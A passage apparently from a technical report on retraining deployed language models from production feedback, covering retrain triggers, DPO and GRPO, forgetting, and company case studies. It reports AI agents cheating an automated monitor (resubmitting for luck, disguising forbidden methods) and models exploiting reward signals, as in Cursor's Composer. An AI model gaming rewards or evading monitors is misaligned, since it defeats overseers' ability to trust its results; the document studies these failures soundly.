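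ADWIN instead retrained too rarely when change was gradual, using only 30% of its rounds. On a set of fraud data, however, it used all of its rounds on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. Dasari attributes this to imbalance in the data, since only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent. A service with a 2% failure rate may therefore have the same problem.

Surprisingly, slow training raised the threshold's accuracy under sudden change, from 49.3% with fast rounds to 71.7% with slow ones. No round could start while another was running, so the threshold could not waste its rounds as quickly. A cooldown, which sets a minimum gap between rounds, deliberately produces the same effect. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) builds one in by clearing the error window after each trigger, so that a new round has to wait for fresh feedback. The paper updated a judge's prompt rather than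 a model's weights, and found no timing that worked best everywhere. Slow rounds only hurt a schedule. When a round took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, every second round was skipped.

Dasari's model was a simple linear classifier that was given the correct answer immediately after each prediction. When it also updated itself after every answer, the choice of trigger made no practical difference. An LLM service is rarely given the correct answer, and Dasari expects alarm-based triggers to perform worse when labels are delayed. For such a service, a sensible default seems to be retraining on a schedule, with a lightweight alarm that alerts a person instead of starting a round.

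### Is a new round worth its cost?

With enough data, a test will detect changes too small to matter. If the invented service scored all 100,000 answers a day, the control chart's upper limit would fall to about 6.7%, and a rise in real failures from 2% to 2.3% would push the share of answers flagged over that limit every other day on average. Whether that justifies a new training round depends on costs that the test doesn't include.

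Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one sum. In simplified form,

$$\text{total cost} = c \times \text{rounds} + e \times \text{wrong outputs}$$

where c is the cost of a round, including staff time and the risk of deploying something new, and e is the cost of one wrong output. On data about electricity prices, they worked out the best schedule with hindsight. When rounds were expensive, the best choice was never to retrain, at 66% accuracy. When a round cost a ninth as much, it was to retrain between five and six times, at 83%. ADWIN at its usual 5% setting retrained about once in both cases, because the cost of a round is not one of its inputs. The researchers' own method, which forecasts how old and new models will perform, came closer to the best schedule in both. These were classifiers too, and forecasting the quality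 of chatbot answers would be harder.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a rule simple enough to use by hand:

$$\text{retrain when } P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of an unnecessary round}}{\text{cost of keeping an outdated model}}$$

Suppose an unnecessary round costs the shop $15,000 and a month of worse answers costs $60,000. Retraining then makes sense once the probability of a real shift passes 25%. This threshold applies to the probability that the model has fallen behind, which after an alarm can be very different from the probability that the flag rate has moved. The paper suggests assuming a higher probability around known events, such as a product launch or a policy change, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

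An unnecessary round can make the model worse. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) tested retraining on synthetic logs with increasing amounts of bad data. Training on everything in the logs lowered scores by up to 43 points. The researchers made the logs themselves and work for the company that built the alternative they were testing, so a drop of this size is possible but not necessarily typical.

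Some failures don't call for training. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change in the users' questions, the document search or the tools may have caused the alarm, and that recalibration, human review or switching off a feature may be the better response. If the shop's search tool still finds last year's returns policy, replacing the document fixes the answers the same day.

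Complaints can overstate how much there is to train on. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) sorted 495 thumbs-down reactions to an assistant at NVIDIA. The team singled out two faults, sending a question to the wrong specialist component (26 reactions) and rewording it wrongly (about 16). The other 453 reactions fell outside both, so a trigger that counted every thumbs-down would have overstated these two faults about twelvefold.

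Atreja and colleagues' system runs this check before training. It groups the failures and sets aside those caused by the prompt, the output format or an ambiguous request. For each remaining group, it writes new inputs of the same kind and runs the deployed model on them to test whether the weakness is systematic or due to chance in the sample.

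## How do flagged outputs change the model's weights?

A flagged conversation gives the training step a prompt (everything the model had read when it answered) and a poor answer. Many methods keep the prompt and discard the answer. A model answers the prompt again, usually several times, the evaluator scores the new answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

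Having the model answer a flagged prompt again makes some false flags harmless. If the judge marked down a good answer by chance, it will probably score the new answers well, and training will change the model little. But if the judge's prompt contains the wrong return period, the judge will mark down every correct new answer too.

### Preparing the prompts

Teams have to remove private details from logs before using them, because information is harder to delete from a model's weights than from a log. In Meta's loop, Nie and colleagues use rules and models to check the logs for identifying details, and safety classifiers screen the same traffic. Only what passes goes to annotators and training runs.

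The team then removes near-duplicates. A small model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings, and the team discards prompts whose embeddings are close together. If 2,000 of the invented service's 6,500 daily flags came from one question about returns, this step would keep only some of them. Finally, the team adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are the first turn of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3% of the samples.

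Models can also pick up unwanted patterns from the prompts used in training. In one experiment, Meta's team hid all emojis from the reward model, so they could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the conversation histories in the prompts, whose style the model tends to copy. The team now cleans the prompts as well as the reward model's inputs.

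The age of the prompts also matters. Meta's team trained the same checkpoint once on prompts from the latest model's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic, then compared the two resulting models in an A/B test. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth (how much people use the product when they use it at all) and 1.6% more breadth (how regularly they use it). Nie and colleagues attribute this to the recent conversations being closer to what the current model does. Recent traffic may also be closer to what users now want to talk about, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

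### Imitating the best answer

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to turn scores into training data. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the team keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold. The team then trains the model to imitate those answers. If the shop's model gives the right return period on a quarter of its attempts, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 90% of the time.

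Meta rebuilds this dataset from recent traffic for every new version. The answers can come from models other than the one being trained. To train a model with 70 billion weights, Meta also uses answers from models with 405 billion weights, which it does not deploy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two versions of the method on maths problems. One took all its answers from the model as it was before training, and the other took them from the model as it changed during training. The versions performed about equally at first, but the second did clearly better later, when the changing model no longer resembled the original. Both are limited because the model imitates every accepted answer equally and learns nothing from the rejected ones.

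Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a pair of answers, one better than the other, without needing a separate reward model during training. It uses the same preference formula as a reward model, but replaces the score of an answer y to a prompt x with

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy called the reference model, and β is a constant the team chooses. Training adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the recorded preferences well. At the start the two models are identical, so every score is zero and the formula gives "thirty days" a 50% chance of beating "sixty days". If β is 0.5, the model's odds of producing "thirty days" rather than "sixty days" must grow about 7.4-fold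 to raise that chance to 73%.

The pairs can come from old logs, which makes DPO convenient for quick repairs. Meta's team first trains on rejection-sampled and other data, then uses DPO to make small fixes for urgent safety or style problems, and then moves on to reinforcement learning. In online DPO, which Meta used for a time, the pairs come from new answers that the current model writes during training.

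### Comparing a group of answers

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the score of every answer. It simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually needs a second large model to predict the policy's score so that training can reward answers that do better than expected. GRPO instead has the policy answer each prompt several times and uses their average score as the expected score, which saves the second model's memory and computation.

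Suppose the shop's model answers the shoe question four times, and the judge scores the answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Only the last gives thirty days. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantages are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last answer more likely and the others less likely, with the strongest push on the last. Each answer is compared only with the others in its group. If the scores had been 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, training would have made the answer with 0.4 more likely even if it was wrong, because its advantage would have been positive.

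GRPO gives each token t in answer i the value below. It averages these values within each answer and then across the group, and training adjusts the weights to raise the result:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token t under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the answer. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability raises the objective, but clipping removes any further gain once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in the best answer from 50% to 60% counts in full, but raising it further to 70% adds nothing.

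The last term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the reference model says "thirty" 60% of the time and "sixty" 40%. If training changes these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.23. If training instead raised an answer's probability from 0.1% to 90%, the divergence would be about 5.9. The penalty is therefore much larger when training promotes a very rare answer than when it shifts probability among common ones.

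Calculating the divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so teams estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that some estimator configurations systematically push the weights in the wrong direction and can make training unstable. Configurations without this bias performed better on both the trained tasks and others.

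In repeated retraining, the choice of reference model also matters. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* makes the current model the new reference at the start of each iteration. Meta uses a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints. In both cases the reference moves with the model, so the model could stay close to its reference in every round and still end up far from where it started.

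Nie and colleagues at Meta compared GRPO with online DPO in an A/B test, using the same starting checkpoint and training data for both. GRPO gave 1.52% more engagement breadth. They think this is because GRPO learns from the scores of all the answers, but they add that other design choices can matter more than the choice between these two algorithms.

### Prompts that teach nothing

If all four answers to the shoe question had scored 0.2, each score would have equalled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the scores would not have changed the weights. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns nothing from a prompt on which it always fails or always succeeds.

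With pass-or-fail scores and eight answers per prompt, the chance that all eight answers get the same score is easy to calculate. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the exact probability for a group of answers, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the average number of answers a model must write to get both a pass and a fail, which is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ for a failure rate $p$.

| Failure rate on the prompt | Chance that all eight answers score the same | Average number of answers until both results appear |
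|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 10% | 43% | 10 |
| 2% | 85% | 50 |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | never |

If every prompt in the invented service had the overall failure rate of 2%, training on random traffic would waste 85% of the groups. Flags help by identifying prompts where failures are more common. *DAPO* (2025) instead samples more prompts than necessary and discards those whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. As the model improves, a larger share of groups contains only correct answers, so the waste grows. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes this method for using compute to generate answers it then discards, and proposes predicting each prompt's difficulty first.

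This also explains why Meta chose prompts whose scores vary widely rather than prompts with low average scores. A low average can mean that the model nearly always fails or, as Meta found, only that the conversation is long. A wide spread means that the model sometimes gives a much better answer than usual, which GRPO needs. Nie and colleagues do not report an A/B test of this choice. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models on images and text, also favours high-variance prompts but fills part of each batch at random to keep other prompts in training.

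Some variation in scores is only noise in the evaluator. If four equally good answers receive 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last has an advantage of 1.73, slightly more than the one correct answer in the shoe example. This happens because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies a small difference. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. Selecting for high score variance removes groups like this one but can favour prompts that the judge grades inconsistently.

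A model that always fails on a prompt needs help from outside the group of sampled answers. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the most common of many sampled answers more likely to be right, but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was right. In those tests, the training seems to have made the model more consistent without extending what it could do. If the shop's model never says "thirty", someone has to write the correct answer, put the rule in the prompt or give the model a hint.

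### Learning from one live answer

GRPO needs several answers to each prompt, but a user normally sees one and reacts to it once, so Meta's team has the model answer logged prompts again and scores the new answers with a reward model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a different method, built on the group's open-source training software, that learns directly from users' reactions to code suggestions. A suggestion counts as accepted if the developer presses Tab and as rejected if she does something else or waits ten seconds. The training algorithm is PPO without the second model, so the reward alone determines whether training makes a suggestion more or less likely.

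RLinf did not have enough users to test this, so it used an LLM judge to score the suggestions from 0 to 10. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9, passing a 32-billion-weight model from the same series that had not had this training and scored 6.5. But both the rewards and the test scores came from an LLM judge, so developers may not have seen as large an improvement.

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the user's next message both as a reward and as a source of hints. They built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and also tested it on agents that write code or operate a computer. Its four components run at the same time without waiting for one another. One serves the model to users, one is the environment in which the agent acts (for a personal assistant, the user's own device), one judges the answers, and one trains the model.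 In the personal assistant tests, the system started an update after every 16 samples.

The judge reads each answer together with what happened next, such as the user's reply or an error message. It votes +1 for success, −1 for failure or 0 if the result is unclear. The majority of several votes becomes the reward, though in most of the tests on general agents the judge voted only once. Each prompt has only one answer, so there is no group average and the reward serves directly as the advantage. Under its instructions, the judge treats any request for a change as a failure, so it would vote −1 if a customer ordered blue shoes and then changed her mind to black.

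A reward of −1 contains no information about what the model should have written. If the customer replies, "Your website says thirty days", the judge can turn that into a short hint, such as "the return period is thirty days". The system adds the hint to the original prompt and runs the model over its original answer again. At each point in the answer, it compares the model's predictions with and without the hint, and training moves the predictions made without the hint towards those made with it. Keeta's loop works similarly but uses a diagnosis and a corrected answer instead of a hint.

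Suppose that after the words "You have", the model gives "thirty" a probability of 20% and "sixty" 75%. With the hint, these become 90% and 5%. The method divides each new probability by the old one and takes the natural logarithm, which is 1.5 for "thirty" and −2.7 for "sixty". It limits these values to between −1 and 1, then multiplies them by the original probabilities, which gives a push of 0.20 towards "thirty" and 0.75 away from "sixty". These figures assume that the four most likely tokens, the only ones the method considers, share nearly all the probability. The reward alone would have pushed every word of the answer down equally, including "You have".

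The limit matters because some hints change the predictions drastically. In a test on maths problems with tools, answers grew longer during training without the limit, and by the end half of them were cut off at the maximum length, compared with a fifth when the limit was used. The judge also writes up to three hints, and the system chooses the one whose most likely tokens overlap most with the model's own.

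To test the assistant, Wang and colleagues simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher with a language model. Each had a preference about style, such as answers without bold text or comments with warm phrases. The researchers counted the sessions before the model's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row, averaged over five runs:

| Method | One model shared by all three users | Separate model for each user |
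|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals worked better than using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, changing the weights was hardly faster than storing the preferences as text, which is simpler to undo. The preferences were also easy to recognise from the wording, so the test gives little evidence about whether the method can correct facts. A user can be wrong about the return period, and a hint based on her mistake would teach the model the same error. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model, and that its weights may store private information.

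### Forgetting

All of a model's abilities depend on the same weights, so correcting one fault can damage another ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on failures makes this more likely because the data no longer resemble the service's normal work. If "thirty days" is the right answer to every example in a training round, the model may start to give that answer for gift cards and warranties too, because no example has a different answer.

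Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than imitating answers from other sources. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning achieved similar results on a new task while preserving more of the model's performance on old ones. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. A model trained to imitate the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model forgot equally little, so the outputs appear to matter more than the algorithm. A model's own answers are already fairly likely under its weights, so learning from them requires smaller changes.

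This protection against forgetting is incomplete. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with GRPO, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on a sequence of tasks still forgot the earlier ones. It concludes that the divergence should be measured on data from the old tasks. GRPO's KL penalty applies to the prompts in the current round, so if those prompts are all about returns, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in how the model answers questions about warranties.

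The usual remedy is replay, which mixes older data into the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) writes it as a second term in the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

A larger λ puts more weight on preserving old behaviour. If the original data are unavailable, the model can generate the replay examples before training starts. In the paper's tests, penalising KL divergence on these examples in the replay term led to the least forgetting, though simply training on them worked almost as well. For the shop, a training round aimed at returns questions would also include questions about warranties and gift cards that the model already answers correctly.

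The right amount of replay is uncertain. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that models kept a substantial amount of what they knew when only 10% of the data was replay, but those models were learning facts from text, not correcting failures by reinforcement. *Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that heavy replay helped with general language tasks but severely harmed code generation. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out that the replay samples must also cover every ability the model might lose, which is difficult when nobody knows in advance which ones those are.

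Meta's results are consistent with these limits. Nie and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 and mixed data from its original training into both the imitation and DPO stages. Their seventh version still scored below the Llama baseline on a hard maths benchmark (50.5% vs 68.0%) and a coding benchmark (66.6% vs 86.0%). The drop was smaller on easier maths problems (92.3% vs 95.1%). Such losses may be acceptable in an app for chatting with characters, but they would matter more in a general assistant.

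Replay also preserves outdated facts. If the shop extends its return period from thirty days to sixty, every old conversation in which the model correctly answered "thirty" becomes a wrong example, and the team has to find and remove it before the next round.

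## What have companies that run such loops reported?

Cursor, Meta, Airbnb and NVIDIA have each published an account of retraining a deployed model on signals from production. Their retraining rounds last from two hours to three months. Each company reported its own results and chose what to measure and publish.

### Learning from users every few hours

Cursor first used such a loop for Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The signal is whether the programmer accepts it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

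$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so showing it pays only when p is above 25%. Below that, the model does better by showing nothing.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Jain mentions no check before release. Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative change, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, programmers who had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75.

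Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, works on whole tasks. In each round, the company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. The new checkpoint must then show no significant drop on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench. A round takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%.

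Cursor gives no confidence intervals and doesn't say how many rounds produced these gains. Chance is probably a smaller concern than the choice of measures, though. If half of all edits normally stay in the code, a test with about 30,000 independent edits in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a relative rise of 2.28%, and Cursor has far more traffic than that. But the first two measures seem very close to the reward itself. The test is therefore good evidence that training raised the signals it was meant to raise, but weaker evidence that the code got better, especially since Composer had at times found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

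The live loop is also only the last stage of Composer's training. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, calls live reinforcement learning "pretty inefficient" because processors sit idle while the company waits for new data. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and a bad attempt wastes only computing time. Cassano adds that the model has to be good before the live loop starts, since people won't use a bad one and so won't supply feedback. He declines to describe the reward.

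Cursor says it still ships improved checkpoints several times a day. But when it announced a later model, Composer 2.5, it credited the improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. It is therefore unclear how much the live loop contributes to the finished product.

### Annotators and monthly versions

Meta's team produced 15 versions of its character model in about 15 months, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The main reward came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences. The annotators also rewrote poor replies and marked those that broke a character's instructions.

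Before release, each version must pass automated safety tests and a review by a red team, whose members try to provoke harmful replies. Developers also check it with benchmarks, reward models and LLM judges. A seven-day A/B test then compares it with the current version, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both the breadth and depth of engagement. The exception, version 12, had overfitted to its reward model and lowered depth by 2.9%. If each version had been equally likely to raise or lower engagement, at least seven of the eight would have raised it only 3.5% of the time. The largest gains that Nie and colleagues report came from different versions. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, while another version raised depth by 19.4%.

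Some of these gains came from new features rather than retraining. Version 9 could generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10 began to send images unprompted, and breadth rose by another 2.1%, though other changes contributed. A company that only retrained its model might see smaller gains.

Depth can also be misleading by itself because it leaves out everyone who didn't use the product that week. Suppose 60 people use it for ten hours and 40 for two hours, an average of 6.8 hours. If a new version drives away ten of the lighter users, the average rises to 7.3, although nobody uses the product more. Breadth rose along with depth in Meta's successful versions, so a loss of lighter users is unlikely to explain their results. Neither measure shows whether people were better off for spending more time with the characters.

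Other measures show more clearly how much a single round achieves. Before launch, human raters preferred each new version to its predecessor in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward models had predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Such small gains added up, and the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

In mildly adversarial conversations scored by an LLM judge, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of prompts, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% across all 15 versions. The decline was also uneven, with a rise from 17.9% to 22.2% between versions 4 and 5.

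These gains came with a loss of general ability that extended beyond maths and coding. On difficult science questions, version 7 scored 39.3%, compared with 46.7% for the Llama model it started from. Version 7 was the last version before launch, so these scores don't show whether the eight later rounds made the loss worse.

Some of the largest improvements came from fixing specific faults the team singled out. For example, the model often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model favoured English replies. The team built training examples from these failures and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

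### Labels from support staff and complaints

At Airbnb, the support workers who use the model also judge its output. Zhao and colleagues had 40 workers label more than 5,000 live cases, about 11 a day each, alongside their normal work. Under the previous system, staff labelled old logs separately and an update took three months, which the new system cut to weeks.

An automated pipeline filters the labels and retrains three models, which find documents, rank them and write the suggested reply. The writing model learns from pairs of better and worse replies by odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which resembles DPO but needs no reference model. The loop doesn't use reinforcement learning. Before deployment, the new models run on stored test cases, where known answers and LLM judges provide the scores. The results, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

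| Measure | Before retraining | Retrained on old-style labels | Retrained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources that people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

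The middle column matters because Airbnb would have gained something from retraining on any decent labels. Old-style labels account for 40% to 70% of each improvement, and live labels for the rest. This split may overstate the live labels' contribution, because the test cases came from the same live system. In practice, workers used the retrained model's suggestions 4.5% more often.

The pipeline's filter is an LLM judge that checks for labels inconsistent with what the worker did and for replies that don't follow instructions. It removed 34.5% of the examples for the writing model. Filtering improved document search and citation choice but made no clear difference to helpfulness or correctness. Even without the filter, the customer has some protection from a bad update because a worker reads each suggestion before deciding whether to use it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the study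 was short, so the results are limited evidence of what happens after many rounds.

NVIDIA's loop depends on complaints from the roughly 800 employees who use its internal assistant each week. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* describes one round, based on three months of feedback. The assistant first routes each question to one of seven specialist components, and it sometimes chose the wrong one. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. An LLM judge flagged 140 such errors, but only 32 (23%) were real, close to the one in four in the invented service. On these counts, 77% of the judge's flags were wrong, but *Adaptive Data Flywheel* gives 77% as the judge's success rate.

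The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to replace a 70-billion-weight router. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 96%, while time per decision fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds.

The unchanged accuracy may partly result from how the team built the data. Besides the 32 corrections, the data contained 729 examples, the same as the number of thumbs-up reactions from users. If the team treated the old router's choice as correct for all 729, the old router would automatically score 729 out of 761, or 96%. The test would then be evidence that a small model can imitate a large one cheaply, but not that routing had improved.

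Staff read 250 complaints and found ten examples of questions that the assistant had reworded wrongly. They gave four of these to a larger model as patterns, and it wrote 5,000 artificial examples. The retrained model scored 77.5% on about 500 of the artificial examples, compared with 73.8% for the model it replaced. With a test this small, the difference could be due to chance, and the examples may not resemble what employees really ask. The team found that reading complaints by hand took too long to continue at scale. It recommends releasing a new version to a small group of users first and keeping a quick way to return to the old one.

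### How much of each loop is automatic?

| Step | Cursor (Composer) | Meta | Airbnb | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging outputs | Software reads users' behaviour | Annotators compare replies, and a reward model learns from them | Support workers, with an LLM judge checking their labels | Users complain, then an LLM judge and staff look for causes |
| Starting a round | One round follows another | The team plans each version | The pipeline runs periodically | The team acted after three months |
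| Preparing the data | Software | Software and annotators, with a mix that the team adjusts | Software | Staff, with artificial examples from a larger model |
| Approving a release | Automated tests; human approval not stated | Automated tests and a red team | Automated tests; human approval not stated | Staff release in stages |

None of these accounts describes a service whose evaluator starts reinforcement learning and releases the result without human approval. Cursor comes closest. Jackson and colleagues describe tests that a checkpoint must pass, but don't say whether a person also approves it. With a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, that person would have to be available day and night. Cursor's staff have, however, rewritten the reward after noticing that the model was exploiting it.

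At Keeta, a person approves each release. The loop that RLinf describes is more automatic, because users' reactions update the model immediately and an A/B test determines whether the updated model is deployed. However, this loop is a software demonstration rather than a deployed service.

The four companies have automated much of the routine work of collecting data and training, but they still rely mostly on people to work out why the model fails and what kind of training would fix it. For example, Meta's staff had to discover that the reward model preferred English before they could correct the Hindi replies.

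### Automating the repair

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a laboratory test of whether AI agents could do this part of the work. The test covered ten known faults, such as deception, invented facts and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, did not deploy any of the models.

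An agent reads earlier research and other agents' results, proposes a training method and writes the code. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate evaluator scores the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents know the names of these benchmarks but never see their test questions. For each benchmark b, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

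$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluator combines these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the others.

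The evaluator also disqualifies a method if the model clearly gets worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. A method that causes a small loss can still pass, and nobody measured damage to other abilities.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains persisted when the researchers tested selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in nearly every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents trained against only one benchmark, however, the improvement didn't extend to others. A retraining loop with a single LLM judge as its evaluator could have the same problem.

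The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents could revise theirs, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck may have raised their score. Chen and colleagues accept that this wasn't a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

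A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards, including their reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, though one lucky resubmission reached the top three for its fault. The rate covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

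In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts. Training on its best dataset, which had about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the checkpoint had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

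The experiment also started with a known fault and a good way to measure it, which deployed services often struggle to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents can contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, particularly on tasks where good work is hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. If the shop's model gives the wrong return period, an agent could test many repairs overnight, provided someone has written a test with the right answer. If a reply sounds tactful but leaves the customer with a false impression, writing the test may be harder than repairing the fault.

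## How does repeated training exploit errors in the evaluator?

The invented service's evaluator catches 1,600 of the 2,000 bad answers each day and misses the other 400. If the service trains on these verdicts, the kinds of bad answer the evaluator catches should become rarer. Training doesn't penalize the kinds it misses, and will make them more common if the evaluator scores them higher than ordinary good answers. Suppose that after several rounds, the caught answers fall to 400 a day and the missed ones rise to 2,000. The service now gives 2,400 bad answers a day, a fifth more than before. But its flag rate has fallen from 6.5% to 5.3%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, still using the old calibration, gives an estimated failure rate of only 0.4%.

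Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, the shop's model might learn to sound certain because the judge rates certain-sounding answers as more accurate than they are. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after a higher reward no longer means better outputs. It can result from many small errors in the evaluator, without any identifiable trick.

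### How much training is too much?

Measuring over-optimisation with human graders would take a very large number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with both the smaller models and the gold model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

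For reinforcement learning, one formula fitted the gold score well:

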